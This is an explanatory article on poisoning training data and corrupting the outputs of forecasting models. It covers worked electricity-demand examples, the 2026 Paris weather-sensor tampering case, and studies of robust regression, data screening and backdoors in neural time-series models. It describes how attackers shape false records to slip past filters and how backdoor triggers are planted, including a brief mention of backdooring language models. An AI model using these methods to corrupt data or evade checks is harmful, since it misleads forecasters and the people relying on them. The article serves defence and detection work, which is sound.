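# Data poisoning and subtle output corruption in forecasting models: how to detect them and estimate the accumulated error

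## What a forecasting model is and where false data can enter

A forecasting model is a rule, fitted to past data, that uses recent observations or text to predict the future. Electricity suppliers use such models to decide how much power to buy for the next day, and hospitals use them to plan beds. Most are statistical formulas or neural networks (programs with many adjustable weights), though some people now also ask language models for forecasts. All depend on data that somebody else measured, stored and passed on, so a person who can alter the data can alter the forecast. Data poisoning means deliberately placing false or misleading records in a model's training data. Output corruption means tampering with the calculation or its results, which can happen even when the data and model are sound. Small changes of either kind are hard to notice because even an untouched model's forecasts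 contain some error.

### A small example: daily electricity demand

Suppose a town uses about 1,000 megawatt-hours (MWh) of electricity a day and its supplier wants a figure for tomorrow. A very simple rule needs two past values:

forecast for tomorrow = a × today's demand + b × demand on the same weekday last week

Fitting the model means finding the weights a and b. An analyst takes two years of records, applies the rule to each day with trial values of a and b, and subtracts the forecast from the outcome to get that day's forecast error. The fitted weights are the pair that makes the sum of the squared errors smallest, a method called least squares. In this example, least squares gives a = 0.6 and b = 0.4. A neural network has thousands or millions of weights, and training software adjusts them in small steps, but they too are fitted to whatever the records contain.

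The input window is the stretch of recent data that the rule needs, here seven days. The horizon is how many time steps ahead the forecast reaches, here one day. If today is Wednesday, today's demand is 1,040 MWh, and last Thursday's demand was 1,000 MWh, the forecast for tomorrow is 0.6 × 1,040 + 0.4 × 1,000 = 1,024 MWh.

The supplier can forecast Friday recursively or directly. A recursive forecast applies the same rule again, using Thursday's forecast in place of the missing measurement. With 980 MWh for last Friday, the result is 0.6 × 1,024 + 0.4 × 980, or about 1,006 MWh. A direct forecast does not use Thursday's forecast as an input. Instead, the analyst fits separate weights for two days ahead, or uses a neural network that forecasts every day of the coming week in one calculation. The two methods often give similar numbers, but they pass on errors differently. If someone adds 50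 MWh to Thursday's forecast before the software feeds it back, Friday's recursive forecast rises by 30 MWh, while the direct forecast does not change.

### Six points of entry

Between the electricity meter and the judgement on whether the model is any good, an attacker can plant an error at six points.

| Point of entry | Access an attacker needs | What a false value changes there |
|---|---|---|
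| Measurement | Physical reach of the meter or sensor, or control of the line on which it reports | Every later use of the reading |
| Stored training records | Permission to write to the archive; for data from the public web, only the ability to publish | The weights, from the next training onward |
| Training process | An account on the training computer, the right to edit its code, or the position of a supplier of ready-made models | The weights, even if every record is true |
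| Inputs at forecast time | Control of the data feed while the model runs | The forecasts made from that feed |
| Calculation and output | Control of the computer, of a software library, or of the file that carries the forecast | The published number, with data and model intact |
| Record of outcomes | Permission to write to the scoring database | The model's apparent accuracy |

Because least squares minimizes squared errors, a training record that is wrong by 500 MWh adds as much to the sum of squares as a hundred records that are each wrong by 50 MWh. A single crude falsification can therefore change the weights a lot, but it is also the easiest kind to see. The pattern of the errors matters as much as their size. An attacker who inflates only the Sunday figures changes the weights, whereas one who multiplies every figure in the demand archive by 1.03 leaves them exactly the same, because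 both sides of the equation grow by the same factor.

Tampering with the calculation leaves no trace in the archive. The fast16 malware worked this way, so someone who inspected only the data would have missed it. Falsifying the record of outcomes changes no forecast at first, but it can hide the damage done by an attack elsewhere or make a sound model look bad until its owner replaces it.

In practice, the categories in the table overlap. Tonight's meter reading is an input for tomorrow's forecast, the outcome against which the supplier scores yesterday's forecast, and, in a few months, a training record. An attacker who falsifies the meter therefore also corrupts the data in three other rows of the table without further access, which is one reason meters deserve attention.

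### What the attacker wants

Some attackers want to make all forecasts worse. A competitor or saboteur, for example, may want the supplier to buy too much power on some days and too little on others. Such an attack takes little skill, but it shows up in the ordinary error statistics. If the model's mean absolute error (MAE, the average size of the forecast errors, ignoring their sign) rises from its usual 24 MWh to 40 MWh, someone will look for the cause.

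An attack that changes one chosen forecast is harder to notice. An attacker who trades electricity might need the forecast for a single day in January to be 200 MWh too low. That error raises the year's MAE by at most 200 / 365, or about 0.55 MWh, which is too small to distinguish from normal year-to-year variation. The easiest way to do this is often an adversarial input, which is an input altered after training so that an unmodified model predicts wrongly. Poisoned training records can also work if the attacker knows well in advance what conditions to expect that day.

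A backdoor is behaviour learned from poisoned data that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The two-weight demand model has little room to hide a backdoor, but in a larger version the trigger might be a small zigzag in three days of readings that lowers the forecast by a tenth. The model would perform as well as a clean one on every test without the zigzag. The attacker has to poison the training data and also put the trigger into the input, unless the pattern occurs there naturally. A small amount of poisoned data can be enough. In one experiment with language models, 250 planted documents were sufficient.

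### Deliberate errors, ordinary faults and real change

Most strange values in an electricity demand archive have innocent causes. A meter sticks and repeats the same number for two days, a clerk enters kilowatt-hours as megawatt-hours, or the change to winter time produces a 25-hour day. Others are correct. When a factory closes, demand drops and stays down, and deleting the new figures as errors will make the model worse. A real change usually shows up in other records too, such as the factory's bills and the load on the nearest substation. Faults tend to be confined to one instrument and to look mechanical, like the stuck meter's repeated number.

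Routine checks assume that errors will look large or odd, and that two instruments will seldom fail in the same way at the same time. An attacker can violate either assumption by choosing the size, timing and place of the errors.

Suppose a check raises an alarm whenever the forecast error exceeds 90 MWh. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30 MWh, the limit is three standard deviations and there is about one false alarm a year. If someone with access to the output then subtracts 15 MWh from every forecast, the expected number of alarms rises from one a year to a little over two, which would not look unusual. Over the same year, the missing amounts add up to 5,475 MWh, more than five days of the town's consumption. A random fault of the same size would have raised some forecasts and lowered others, so most of the error would have cancelled out.

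Falsified readings can be even harder to detect. If the attacker adds 15 MWh to each day's meter reading instead, both inputs of the rule include the extra 15 MWh after a week. Because the weights 0.6 and 0.4 sum to one, the forecast also rises by 15 MWh. The forecast and the recorded outcome are then too high by the same amount, so a check on forecast errors cannot detect the attack. Only a comparison with a source outside the chain, such as a second meter that the attacker cannot reach, would show the difference.

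### The temperature sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport

A case from April 2026 shows that the first point of entry may require little access. Polymarket is an online platform where people bet on future events, such as the highest temperature in Paris on a given day. Until 19 April, it settled the Paris temperature bets using readings from a Charles de Gaulle airport station belonging to Météo-France, the national weather service.

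On the evening of 6 April the recorded temperature there rose by about 4 °C within 12 minutes, to 22.5 °C, and then fell back, according to Ta Nea's *Polymarket* (2026), a Greek newspaper's account of reporting by the French broadcaster BFMTV. For the second spike, on 15 April, Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that the station's reading fell slowly from 18.8 °C in the late afternoon to 16.9 °C, then reached 21.9 °C twelve minutes later. None of the neighbouring stations recorded a similar jump. This is better evidence of false data than the sharp drop in humidity at about the same time, because relative humidity falls whenever air warms without taking up moisture.

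Each spike became the day's highest reading and so decided the bets. DL News' *Polymarket bettors bag big win betting on the weather* reports that on 6 April an account less than 30 days old turned $735 into nearly $14,000. It gives the winning temperature as 21 °C, while *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026) gives 22 °C. For 15 April, NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) describes a $119 bet that made a profit of $21,398. The bettor staked about 20 times more than usual on 18 °C not being the day's maximum, and later deleted the account. The two contracts together drew about $1.4 million in bets, and Insurance Journal reported that each had more than double the usual volume for Paris temperature bets that month.

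Météo-France sent technicians to inspect the station and then filed a complaint with the airport police for tampering with an automated data processing system. The agency told DL News that it relied on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments" and an analysis of the data. The Paris prosecutor's cybercrime unit opened an investigation on 4 May and gave it to OFAC, the French police office for cybercrime. That date comes from ANJ's *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026), the French gambling regulator's 17 July notice explaining why it had ordered internet providers to block Polymarket. The notice does not identify a suspect or include a finding on the cause.

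The readings, the winnings, the complaint and the investigation are established, but the method is not. The popular story that somebody held a battery-powered hairdryer to the sensor goes back to speculation on the forum of Infoclimat, a French association of weather enthusiasts, according to Kennedy and colleagues. NPR also found guesses that it was a cigarette lighter. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist whose company certifies weather data for insurers, told DL News that a portable heat source near the housing could raise the reading by several degrees within minutes, which makes the story plausible but doesn't confirm it. ANJ wrote that sensors "may have been hacked", so it is still unclear whether someone heated the sensor or gained access by computer.

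The reports concern a suspected falsification of a measurement. They do not show that anyone poisoned a forecasting model, or that the two spikes caused any model to forecast wrongly. The effect on a model would depend on how it uses the station's data. Readings that are 5 °C too high for a quarter of an hour raise the day's mean temperature by about 0.05 °C, which would matter in hardly any application. The daily maximum can change far more. On 15 April, the spike raised it by 3.1 °C, from 18.8 to 21.9 °C. A demand model that subtracts, say, 8 MWh for each degree of the daily maximum would have forecast demand about 25 MWh too low.

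Members of Infoclimat pointed out the 6 April spike at about 9.30 that evening, some two and a half hours after it happened, but a second spike still followed nine days later. According to Ta Nea, Polymarket switched to a station at Le Bourget airport without announcing it and did not reverse any payouts. Ta Nea also cites critics who objected that the bets still depended on a single data provider. A forecast of a 19 °C maximum for 15 April matched the real weather but counts as an error against the official record. That record can also become training data, and a model later fitted to daily maxima from Charles de Gaulle will treat 6 and 15 April as warm days unless someone has flagged or removed the readings.

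## Screening training records for planted values

The harm a false training record does depends on its size, its position among the genuine records, and how many other records shift the model in the same direction. A few lines of arithmetic show this for a model with a single weight.

### How false records bend a fitted line

Suppose the town's supplier wants to know how demand responds to cold. For each day in the archive, x measures how much colder than average the day was (warm days have a negative x), and y measures how far demand lay above average, both in convenient units. The model is a line through the origin, y = slope × x, and least squares gives

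slope = (sum of x × y) / (sum of x²)

The archive holds 1,000 days of unpoisoned records, whose squared inputs sum to 1,000. The true slope is 2, and demand scatters around the line with a standard deviation of 1. The sum of x × y is then close to 2,000, so the fitted slope is about 2. Random scatter alone typically moves it by about 0.03.

An attacker now adds ten days with x = 3 and y = 0, which are very cold days without any extra demand. Each one adds 9 to the denominator and nothing to the numerator, so the slope falls to 2,000 / 1,090 = 1.83. That drop is far larger than chance would produce, but the false records stand out. Real demand at x = 3 is around 6, so the false values are six standard deviations too low. They are still 5.5 standard deviations below the line fitted with the false records included.

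To stay inconspicuous, the attacker can enter y = 5 instead, which is only one standard deviation below the true line. About one in six genuine records falls at least that far below it. Ten such false records lower the slope to 2,150 / 1,090 = 1.97, which is within the random scatter. A hundred lower it to 3,500 / 1,900 = 1.84, nearly as far as the ten crude records did. However many the attacker adds, the slope cannot fall below 5 / 3, or 1.67, because a line with that slope passes through the false records themselves.

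Each inconspicuous record therefore has less effect, so the attacker needs more of them. How much this helps the defender depends on how hard it is to add a record. An attacker who has to heat a sensor by hand each time will not manage a hundred days, but one with write access to the archive can add a hundred days of records in a second. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* that sensors often come from only a few suppliers and share the same flaws, so an attacker who can compromise one can compromise many with little extra effort.

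A hundred days at exactly x = 3 would also look odd because, if the inputs follow a bell curve, only about six of the 1,000 genuine days lie above 2.5. A careful attacker would spread the false days over milder weather, where each one affects the slope less, so they would need even more of them.

### Robust fitting and the breakdown point

Statisticians have long had fitting methods that limit the effect of bad records. They compare these methods by their breakdown point, the smallest share of records that someone must control to push the result arbitrarily far. The median, the middle value of a sorted list, has a breakdown point of one half. The breakdown point is practically zero for the average and for least squares, since one absurd value among a thousand can move either result anywhere.

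Huber's method treats small gaps between a record and the line as least squares does, but caps the record's pull once the gap passes a threshold. This limits the effect of an absurd y, but a record with an absurd x can still drag the line towards it, so the breakdown point remains practically zero. Trimming means fitting the line, discarding the records furthest from it, refitting to the rest, and repeating until the selection no longer changes. Its breakdown point is roughly the share of records it discards, up to one half.

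The table gives the slope each method estimates in the example. It assumes bell-shaped noise, a Huber threshold of 1.345 standard deviations (the usual choice) and a defender who happens to trim exactly as many records as the attacker added.

| False records at x = 3 | Least squares | Huber | Trimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 10 with value 0 | 1.83 | 1.95 | 2.00 |
| 10 with value 5 | 1.97 | 1.97 | 1.97 |
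| 100 with value 5 | 1.84 | 1.83 | 1.80 |

Trimming removes all ten crude records, but both robust methods do slightly worse than least squares against the hundred inconspicuous ones. These false records lie only about half a standard deviation from the line fitted to the poisoned data, closer than most genuine records, so trimming discards a hundred genuine days and keeps every false one. Many of the discarded days are cold ones with demand far above that line, and removing them lowers the slope. Breakdown refers only to unlimited damage, so a method with a high breakdown point can still let an attacker lower the slope by a tenth.

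### Poisoned regression in experiments, 2018 and 2026

Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) describe *Manipulating Machine Learning* as the first systematic study of poisoned linear regression. It is now mainly of historical interest, but later work still uses its trimming method as a benchmark. They took 1,400 records from each of three public datasets, on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, interest rates on Lending Club loans, and house prices. They used a third of the records for training and varied the poisoning rate from 4 to 20%. The stronger of their two new attacks requires access to the data and the model, and adjusts each false record step by step in the direction that most raises the model's error. The weaker one needs only the averages and correlations of the data and the ability to query the model.

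The attacks multiplied the mean squared error by a factor of up to 155.7. At a poisoning rate of 20%, one of the warfarin models changed its recommended dose by 139% for the median patient and by 359% or more for a tenth of the patients. At 8%, the median change was still 75%. These doses were recalculated from old patient records, and nobody received them.

Standard robust methods did badly. On the house prices, Huber's method had 3.28 times the error of the undefended model. RANSAC, which fits random subsets and looks for one with few outliers, reduced the error but left it at 4.66 times the clean model's. The trimming method, which Jagielski and colleagues call TRIM, kept the error within 1% of the clean model's in every test and took about 0.02 seconds.

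They also proved a bound on the error of ordinary least squares with trimming. If there are α false records per honest record, the trimmed model's mean squared error on some subset containing a share 1 − α of the honest records is at most 1 / (1 − α) times the clean model's mean squared error on all of them. With one false record for every five honest ones, the factor is 1.25. The bound holds whatever the false values are, but only if trimming finds the best of all possible selections, and the step-by-step procedure can stop at a worse one. In this example, the bound also leaves out a fifth of the honest records, which in a demand archive could be all the cold days.

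The 2026 experiments by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues show how much TRIM's success depended on attackers who wanted maximum damage. They programmed their attack to raise the model's error while keeping the false records near the lines one standard deviation above and below the clean fit, and they varied the weight between these two aims. The value 5 in the example lies on the lower line. They tested linear models and neural networks on loan and heart disease data, and only linear models on Boston house prices and household energy use.

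Inconspicuous attacks did less damage than crude ones when no defence was used, but could do more when one was. TRIM, Huber's method and SEVER, which searches for records with an unusual influence on the model's weights, mostly helped against crude attacks when the poisoning rate was low, for example below 15%. Against the most cautious attack, most of these defences left the linear models with a larger error than no defence. On the loan data, the defences did even worse for neural networks.

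Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose a defence called BayesClean. It fits a linear model that gives each prediction an uncertainty band, and it discards the records that lie outside their band. When false records conflict with genuine ones, the estimated noise grows and the band widens, so BayesClean, unlike TRIM, does not need an estimate of the number of false records. In an artificial example, TRIM began to miss false records at a poisoning rate of about 24% even when given the correct number, while BayesClean still removed them at 30%. On the real datasets, BayesClean did better than most other defences once the poisoning rate exceeded 20 to 30%.

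This is promising, but the test conditions differ from those in a forecasting archive. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues split their data at random to keep gradual change out of the results, but demand does change over the years. They also ran the same attack against every defence, so we don't yet know how well BayesClean handles an attack designed around its band.

### Electricity load and product demand

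Research on poisoned load forecasts has mostly used random alterations. *Benchmarking robustness of load forecasting models under data integrity attacks* (Luo, Hong and Fang, 2018) multiplied randomly chosen values in a public load archive by random factors, then forecast a year ahead. Of four common model types, support vector regression (which ignores small errors and counts larger ones in proportion to their size) was the most robust, followed closely by ordinary linear regression. All four failed when the alterations became large. In response, Luo, Hong and Fang's *Robust regression models for load forecasting* (2018) used repeated fits that give less weight to records far from the fit.

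A later paper by Luo, Hong and colleagues (2022), *A robust support vector regression model for electric load forecasting*, has the most detailed figures. They trained on two years of hourly load from 20 zones combined, tested on the following year, and repeated each attack ten times with different random hours. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the actual load when they raised the load in the chosen hours, with increases averaging 50% and a standard deviation of 50 percentage points across those increases.

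| Share of training hours altered | Least squares | Reweighted least squares | Least absolute errors | Weighted support vector model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.2 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.4 |
| 40% | 17.4 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| 50% | 22.7 | 10.4 | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| 60% | 27.4 | 21.9 | 10.4 | 5.8 |
| 70% | 32.5 | 29.2 | 20.6 | 9.6 |
| 80% | 37.2 | 35.3 | 31.2 | 19.3 |

With 40% of the hours altered, the robust methods lose no accuracy, while the least-squares error more than triples. The robust methods' errors rise steeply once about half the hours are altered, which is the theoretical limit. The weighted support vector model seems to beat that limit only because the false values were scattered, so the unaltered hours still formed the densest group even as a minority. A coordinated attack is therefore worse than a random one of the same average size. When Luo and colleagues halved the standard deviation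 of the alterations to 25 points, the weighted model's error with 70% of the hours altered rose from 9.6% to 28.3%.

Anyone who plotted an archive with 40% of its hours changed by 50% would notice the problem. The experiments provide little evidence about small, consistent changes, which are harder to detect. If someone raises every load in the archive by 3%, the gaps between the records and the fitted line also grow by 3%, so every record looks as normal as before. No method that relies on these gaps can detect the change.

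Later papers have mainly improved how to choose which records to discard. VandenHeuvel, Wu and Wang (2023), in *Robust regression for electricity demand forecasting against cyberattacks*, let the data determine how much to trim and report better results than with fixed settings. Jiao, Tang and colleagues adapted Huber's method for load forecasting because extreme outliers are easy to find but carefully designed attacks escape detection. *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ₀ Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) tests another robust fitting method on the same kind of load model and mentions a 2018 cyberattack on a major US provider of load forecasts.

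Supply-chain researchers have studied a different aim, controlling the forecast for one chosen case while leaving overall accuracy unchanged. Suppose the supplier's model has a separate weight for public holidays, and the two-year archive contains 20 of them. That weight is roughly the average gap on those 20 days. An attacker who lowers ten of them by 20 MWh each, well within the usual noise of 30 MWh, lowers every future holiday forecast by about 10 MWh. The ten altered records are 1.4% of all days but half of the holidays. A defender who relies on a robust fit with a high overall breakdown point should therefore also count how many records support each weight.

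### Neural time-series models

Evidence on neural forecasting models is thinner, and much of it mixes false training data with altered inputs at forecast time. Krishan, Mohapatra and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (2024), trained recurrent networks on four years of one household's electricity use and on sensor readings from hard disks. They shifted the training inputs slightly in the direction that raises the network's error, and found the changes hard to see in a plot. After they retrained with similarly altered examples and hardened the weights, the error was 72% lower than the attacked network's for electricity and 95% lower for hard disks. The defended networks had trained on the kind of noise that the attacker used, so an unfamiliar attack could leave a larger error.

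In *Breaking Boundaries*, Ilbert and Zhang (2023) assumed an attacker who can alter any time step in the recorded traffic of any mobile phone base station. They placed two networks in front of the forecasting model, one to recognise altered stretches of data and one to remove the alterations. They reported that the combination kept up to 92% of the original model's performance on clean data, and that its mean squared error on altered data was up to 2.5 times lower than that of the methods they compared it with. But they allowed alterations of 10 to 40% of the full range of traffic. For the town's electricity supplier, with daily demand between perhaps 800 and 1,200 MWh, that would mean changes of up to 40 to 160 MWh, much larger than a patient attacker needs.

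Both papers predate 2025. The neural networks that Carnerero-Cano and colleagues attacked in 2026 were not forecasting networks, and their training records had no time order. There is still no comparable test of inconspicuous training records against a modern forecasting network. (Backdoors in such networks are a separate problem.)

### Screening an archive step by step

The simplest check, which needs no statistics, is to list every person, program and outside supplier that can write to the archive, and to compare the archive with its state when the model was last trained. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, makes the comparison reliable because in practice any later edit changes it. If last January's load file has a new fingerprint and nobody recorded a correction, someone has to explain the difference. The work is mostly careful record-keeping, since honest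 corrections are common and each one needs a signed entry. Hashes cannot detect a value that was false before anyone stored it. The suspect temperatures from Charles de Gaulle apparently arrived from the real station, so a hash check would not have flagged them. An insider with a valid account can also sign a false correction.

Range checks compare each value with what is physically possible, and neighbour checks compare it with readings from nearby instruments. The first spike at Charles de Gaulle would have passed a range check but failed both a sensible limit on the rate of change and a comparison with neighbouring stations. Yue, Hong and Wang (2019), in *Descriptive analytics based anomaly detection for cybersecure load forecasting*, looked for such anomalies in load data before fitting a model, as several winners of forecasting competitions had done.

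These checks catch crude falsifications and most faults, but someone has to review the alarms. Two years of hourly data contain 17,520 values, and a limit of three standard deviations flags about 47 of them even if all are genuine and the noise is normally distributed. The checks miss changes that stay within the noise. They also miss changes that affect all the neighbours equally, so it makes sense to include at least one neighbour that belongs to a different operator.

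The analyst can then fit the model twice, once with least squares and once with a robust method. A large difference between the weights is a reason to look at the records that the robust fit discarded. If they come from one meter, one month or one user account, tampering or a fault is likely. If they are heatwaves and holidays, the robust fit is probably discarding the information the supplier needs most. VandenHeuvel and colleagues describe the central difficulty as removing as many outliers as possible while keeping enough clean data. Agreement between the two fits is only weak evidence that the data are clean, since in the example above they differed by no more than 0.04 while both slopes were much too low.

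Influence measures show how much the model depends on particular records. The simplest is to leave out a record, refit the model and see how far the weights move. Removing one of the ten crude records in the example raises the slope by about 0.015, several times the change that most clean records cause when removed. The slope rises by only 0.0008 when one of the hundred inconspicuous records is removed, and many clean records have as large an effect. Jagielski and colleagues found the same weakness in RONI, a method from spam filtering that tests each record by its effect on accuracy. On the house-price data, the model's error was 18% higher with RONI than with no defence, and RONI took almost 16 seconds, compared with 0.02 for TRIM.

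Leaving out whole groups of records works better. If all hundred false days came from one data supplier, leaving out that supplier's records restores the slope to 2.00, a change of 0.16 compared with about 0.03 expected by chance. The groups come from the provenance records, and the method requires one extra fit per meter, supplier, account or month, which takes a lot of computing time for a large neural network. The method misses false records that the attacker has spread over many sources. It can also cast suspicion on an honest but unusual source, such as the only meter in an industrial district.

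Influence measures work better with a small trusted dataset, because the analyst can look for the training records that most worsen the forecasts for that dataset. DUTI, a method that does this, performed well in the experiments by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, except on the house prices. For the supplier, a few months of readings from a second meter under separate control could serve as the trusted set. The second meter would cost money, and the approach only works if the attacker cannot reach the meter or its readings.

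### Training on separate partitions

The last step limits the damage without identifying any false record. The analyst divides the archive into, say, 21 groups, fits a separate model to each, and uses the median of the 21 forecasts. Each false record can affect only its own group's model. If ten or fewer groups contain false records, at least 11 models are unaffected, and the median lies within the range of their forecasts, however extreme or well disguised the false values are. Levine and Feizi proved the corresponding result for classifiers, which choose between categories by majority vote, in *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2021).

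In the example, three false records can typically move the median slope by at most about 0.05, and ten by at most about 0.27. With ordinary least squares, a single record can move the slope by any amount. However, each model is trained on only a twenty-first of the data. The random error of the slope rises only from about 0.03 to 0.04, but a neural network that needs years of examples would lose much more accuracy.

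The guarantee fails once eleven of the 21 groups contain planted records. If the hundred inconspicuous records are spread evenly, each group receives about five of them, and all 21 slopes fall to around 1.84, as does their median. *Robust Nonparametric Regression under Poisoning Attack* (2023) reports the same failure in an experiment, where the median over 20 randomly formed groups did no better than an ordinary fit.

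Forecasting archives are also harder to split into groups because one reading appears in several training examples. In the supplier's rule from the previous section, Tuesday's demand is the outcome for Tuesday and an input for both Wednesday and the following Tuesday. If the analyst shuffles the examples before grouping them, one false reading can contaminate three groups. Splitting the archive into whole blocks of time avoids this if the analyst drops examples that span two blocks, but some models may then have no winter data in their training set.

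Grouping records by source is often better. If no meter or supplier has records in more than one group, an attacker who controls one supplier can corrupt only one group, however many records they falsify. The guarantee then depends on the number of compromised sources, which is usually easier to estimate than the number of false records. Grouping by source requires enough independent sources that measure the same thing, which a small town with one main meter doesn't have.

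### Records designed to pass the filters

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang raised the main objection to this kind of screening in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018). They treated the filter's limits as constraints and searched for the most harmful records that would still pass. They also placed false records close together, so that each had near neighbours and looked normal. With 3% false records, they raised the error of a spam filter from 3% to 24% and that of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%, despite several common filters. These percentages do not carry over from classifiers to forecasts, but the hundred records at x = 3 and the results of Carnerero-Cano and colleagues show that harmful records can pass screening in forecasting too.

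Certified defences guarantee a limit on the damage from any possible false values, whether or not the records pass a filter. The partition guarantee and the proof for trimming both provide such a limit. It holds only if the number of false records or compromised sources does not exceed a maximum that the defender has to assume, and no statistical test can confirm that assumption. The limit may also be too wide to be useful. For example, if a slope of 2 could shift by 0.27, the forecast for a very cold day could be 13% off.

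Filters and certificates therefore complement each other. Filters force an attacker to use many weak records instead of a few strong ones, and access controls make it harder to plant that many. Partitions by source limit the effect of any poisoned records that still get through. An attacker who can make a small, consistent change to the records of every source gets past all three defenses, and only a comparison with data from outside the archive would reveal the change. Even a modest error in a weight matters, because a recursive forecast applies that weight at every step. It is better to set suspicious records aside than to delete them, since an investigation and any retraining will need them.

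### Official guidance and the EU AI Act

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners published an information sheet on AI data security in 2025. According to ExecutiveGov, a news site about the US government, it advises agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and companies to verify the provenance of data as they collect it and to check its quality. The sheet also recommends checking stored data with cryptographic hashes and digitally signing revisions. These measures correspond to the first steps above. The advice is not legally binding. Hashes and signatures protect data only once someone applies them.

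Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act requires the technical safeguards of high-risk AI systems to include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that manipulate the training data. The same paragraph covers manipulated pre-trained components and adversarial inputs. The paragraph does not prescribe a test or a tolerable poisoning rate, so a provider has to justify its own choice of measures.

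The duty was originally to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and the later one to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. Annex III includes safety components in the supply of electricity. A load forecast that operators use to keep the grid stable could count as one, while a forecast that only guides power purchases probably would not.

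## Testing neural forecasting models for hidden triggers

Screening training data can miss planted records, and someone who buys a finished model may never see that data. In both cases, only the trained model is left to examine. Ordinary accuracy checks cannot reveal a backdoor because it stays inactive without its trigger. Most methods for finding backdoors come from research on image classifiers, and few of them work on forecasting models.

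### How a forecasting backdoor differs from one in a classifier

A backdoored classifier might label a stop sign as a speed limit sign when it has a certain sticker. The number of labels is limited, so a tester can check each one by searching for a small change that pushes every image towards it. A forecast is a series of continuous values, and the attacker can choose any path as the target, such as a rise and fall in demand over the next seven hours, so a tester can't check every possible target.

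Training examples also overlap, which makes it hard to say which ones count as poisoned. *BACKTIME* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced backdoors for models that forecast several related series at once. Its training examples consist of 12 past and 12 future steps, and the attack writes a four-step trigger into the record, followed directly by seven steps of the target pattern. Because the window slides forward one step at a time, 34 examples contain at least one of these 11 false steps. Nine of them have the whole trigger in their input, and only one of those nine also has the whole pattern in its outcome.

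The attacker may also alter only some of the variables, which researchers call channels. PEMS03, a common test dataset, has three months of five-minute traffic readings from 358 road sensors in California. Lin and colleagues altered 30% of its channels, or about 107 sensors.

They describe their usual setting as a poisoning rate of 3%, but this is the share of time steps at which a trigger ends and a pattern begins. Each such moment brings 11 false steps. If none of them overlap, a third of all time steps in the training data contain false values, and about a tenth of all readings are false. The 3% is therefore not comparable with the poisoning rates in the previous section.

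### Clean error and attack error

Two averages describe how well a backdoor works. The clean error is the ordinary MAE, measured on inputs without the trigger. The attack error puts the attacker's target in place of the actual value:

attack error = average size of (forecast − attacker's target), for inputs with the trigger

Suppose an attacker wants the town's three-day forecast to read 900, 850 and 900 MWh. If the backdoored model forecasts 910, 870 and 905 MWh when the trigger is present, the attack error is about 12 MWh. A sound model that forecasts 1,000, 1,005 and 995 MWh has an attack error of about 117 MWh. A low attack error means a successful attack, so a defender wants the error to be high.

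A forecast can have a high attack error and still be wrong. A model that forecasts 2,000 MWh every day when the trigger is present misses the attacker's target by more than 1,100 MWh, but its forecasts are useless to the supplier. A defender also can't calculate the attack error of a suspect model without knowing the trigger and the target, so the measure is meant for experiments in which the researchers planted the backdoor themselves.

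### Three attacks and the access they need

All three of the following attacks are laboratory experiments on recorded data.

| Attack | Access before or during training | Longest forecast | Default share poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| BackTime (2024) | Write access to the training data | 12 steps | 3% of moments, 30% of channels |
| BadTime (2025) | Control of the training itself | 720 steps | 10% of training windows |
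| TDBA (2026) | Write access to the training data | 12 steps, with a delayed pattern | 3% of moments, 30% of channels |

BackTime, the attack by Lin and colleagues, does not require knowledge of the victim's model. The attacker uses a stand-in forecasting model to tune a separate neural network, which shapes each trigger to fit the recent readings. On PEMS03, models trained on clean data had an average error of 17.3 across three types of neural network. Without a trigger, their forecasts differed from the attacker's target pattern by an average of 35.6. After poisoning, the average error was 18.2 on clean data and 17.5 against the target pattern, so the models matched the attacker's pattern about as closely as they normally matched real traffic. Even a fixed random trigger reduced the error against the target pattern to 22.0.

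Lin and colleagues also found that a backdoor is easiest to implant at moments that a clean model forecasts badly, which are the moments BackTime alters. A defender who has to check records by hand could start there. Two anomaly detectors trained on clean data were of little help in finding the altered stretches in five datasets. Their AUCs lay between 0.50 and 0.65. The AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen altered item a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5.

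The influence of a short trigger fades before it reaches the later steps of a longer forecast. In *BadTime*, Xiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) extended the attack to 720 steps, or 30 days of hourly values. They spread the trigger over several channels, placed each part at the delay with the strongest effect, and gave the poisoned examples extra weight during training. They report that the error against the attacker's target was on average 57% lower than BackTime's, and that the error on clean data changed by less than 1%. The attack still worked with 1% of the training windows poisoned.

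The attacker can add that extra weight only by running the training. Xiang and colleagues assume that the victim uploads its data and model design to a training service under the attacker's control. Companies rent such services, but they can choose a provider they trust, and they still have their own clean data. Of the defences Xiang and colleagues tried, only further training on half of that data removed the backdoor almost completely, and a customer with enough computing power to do this might not have needed the service.

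In BackTime, the false pattern starts directly after the trigger and at the same time in every channel. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction with TDBA, an attack that encodes a separate delay for each channel in the shape of the trigger. On weather data, one version of TDBA had an attack error of 3.7, compared with 23.2 for BackTime, with almost the same clean error. The gap was smaller on PEMS03, at 17.2 compared with 22.0. An anomaly detector again did no better than guessing, with AUCs between 0.49 and 0.53.

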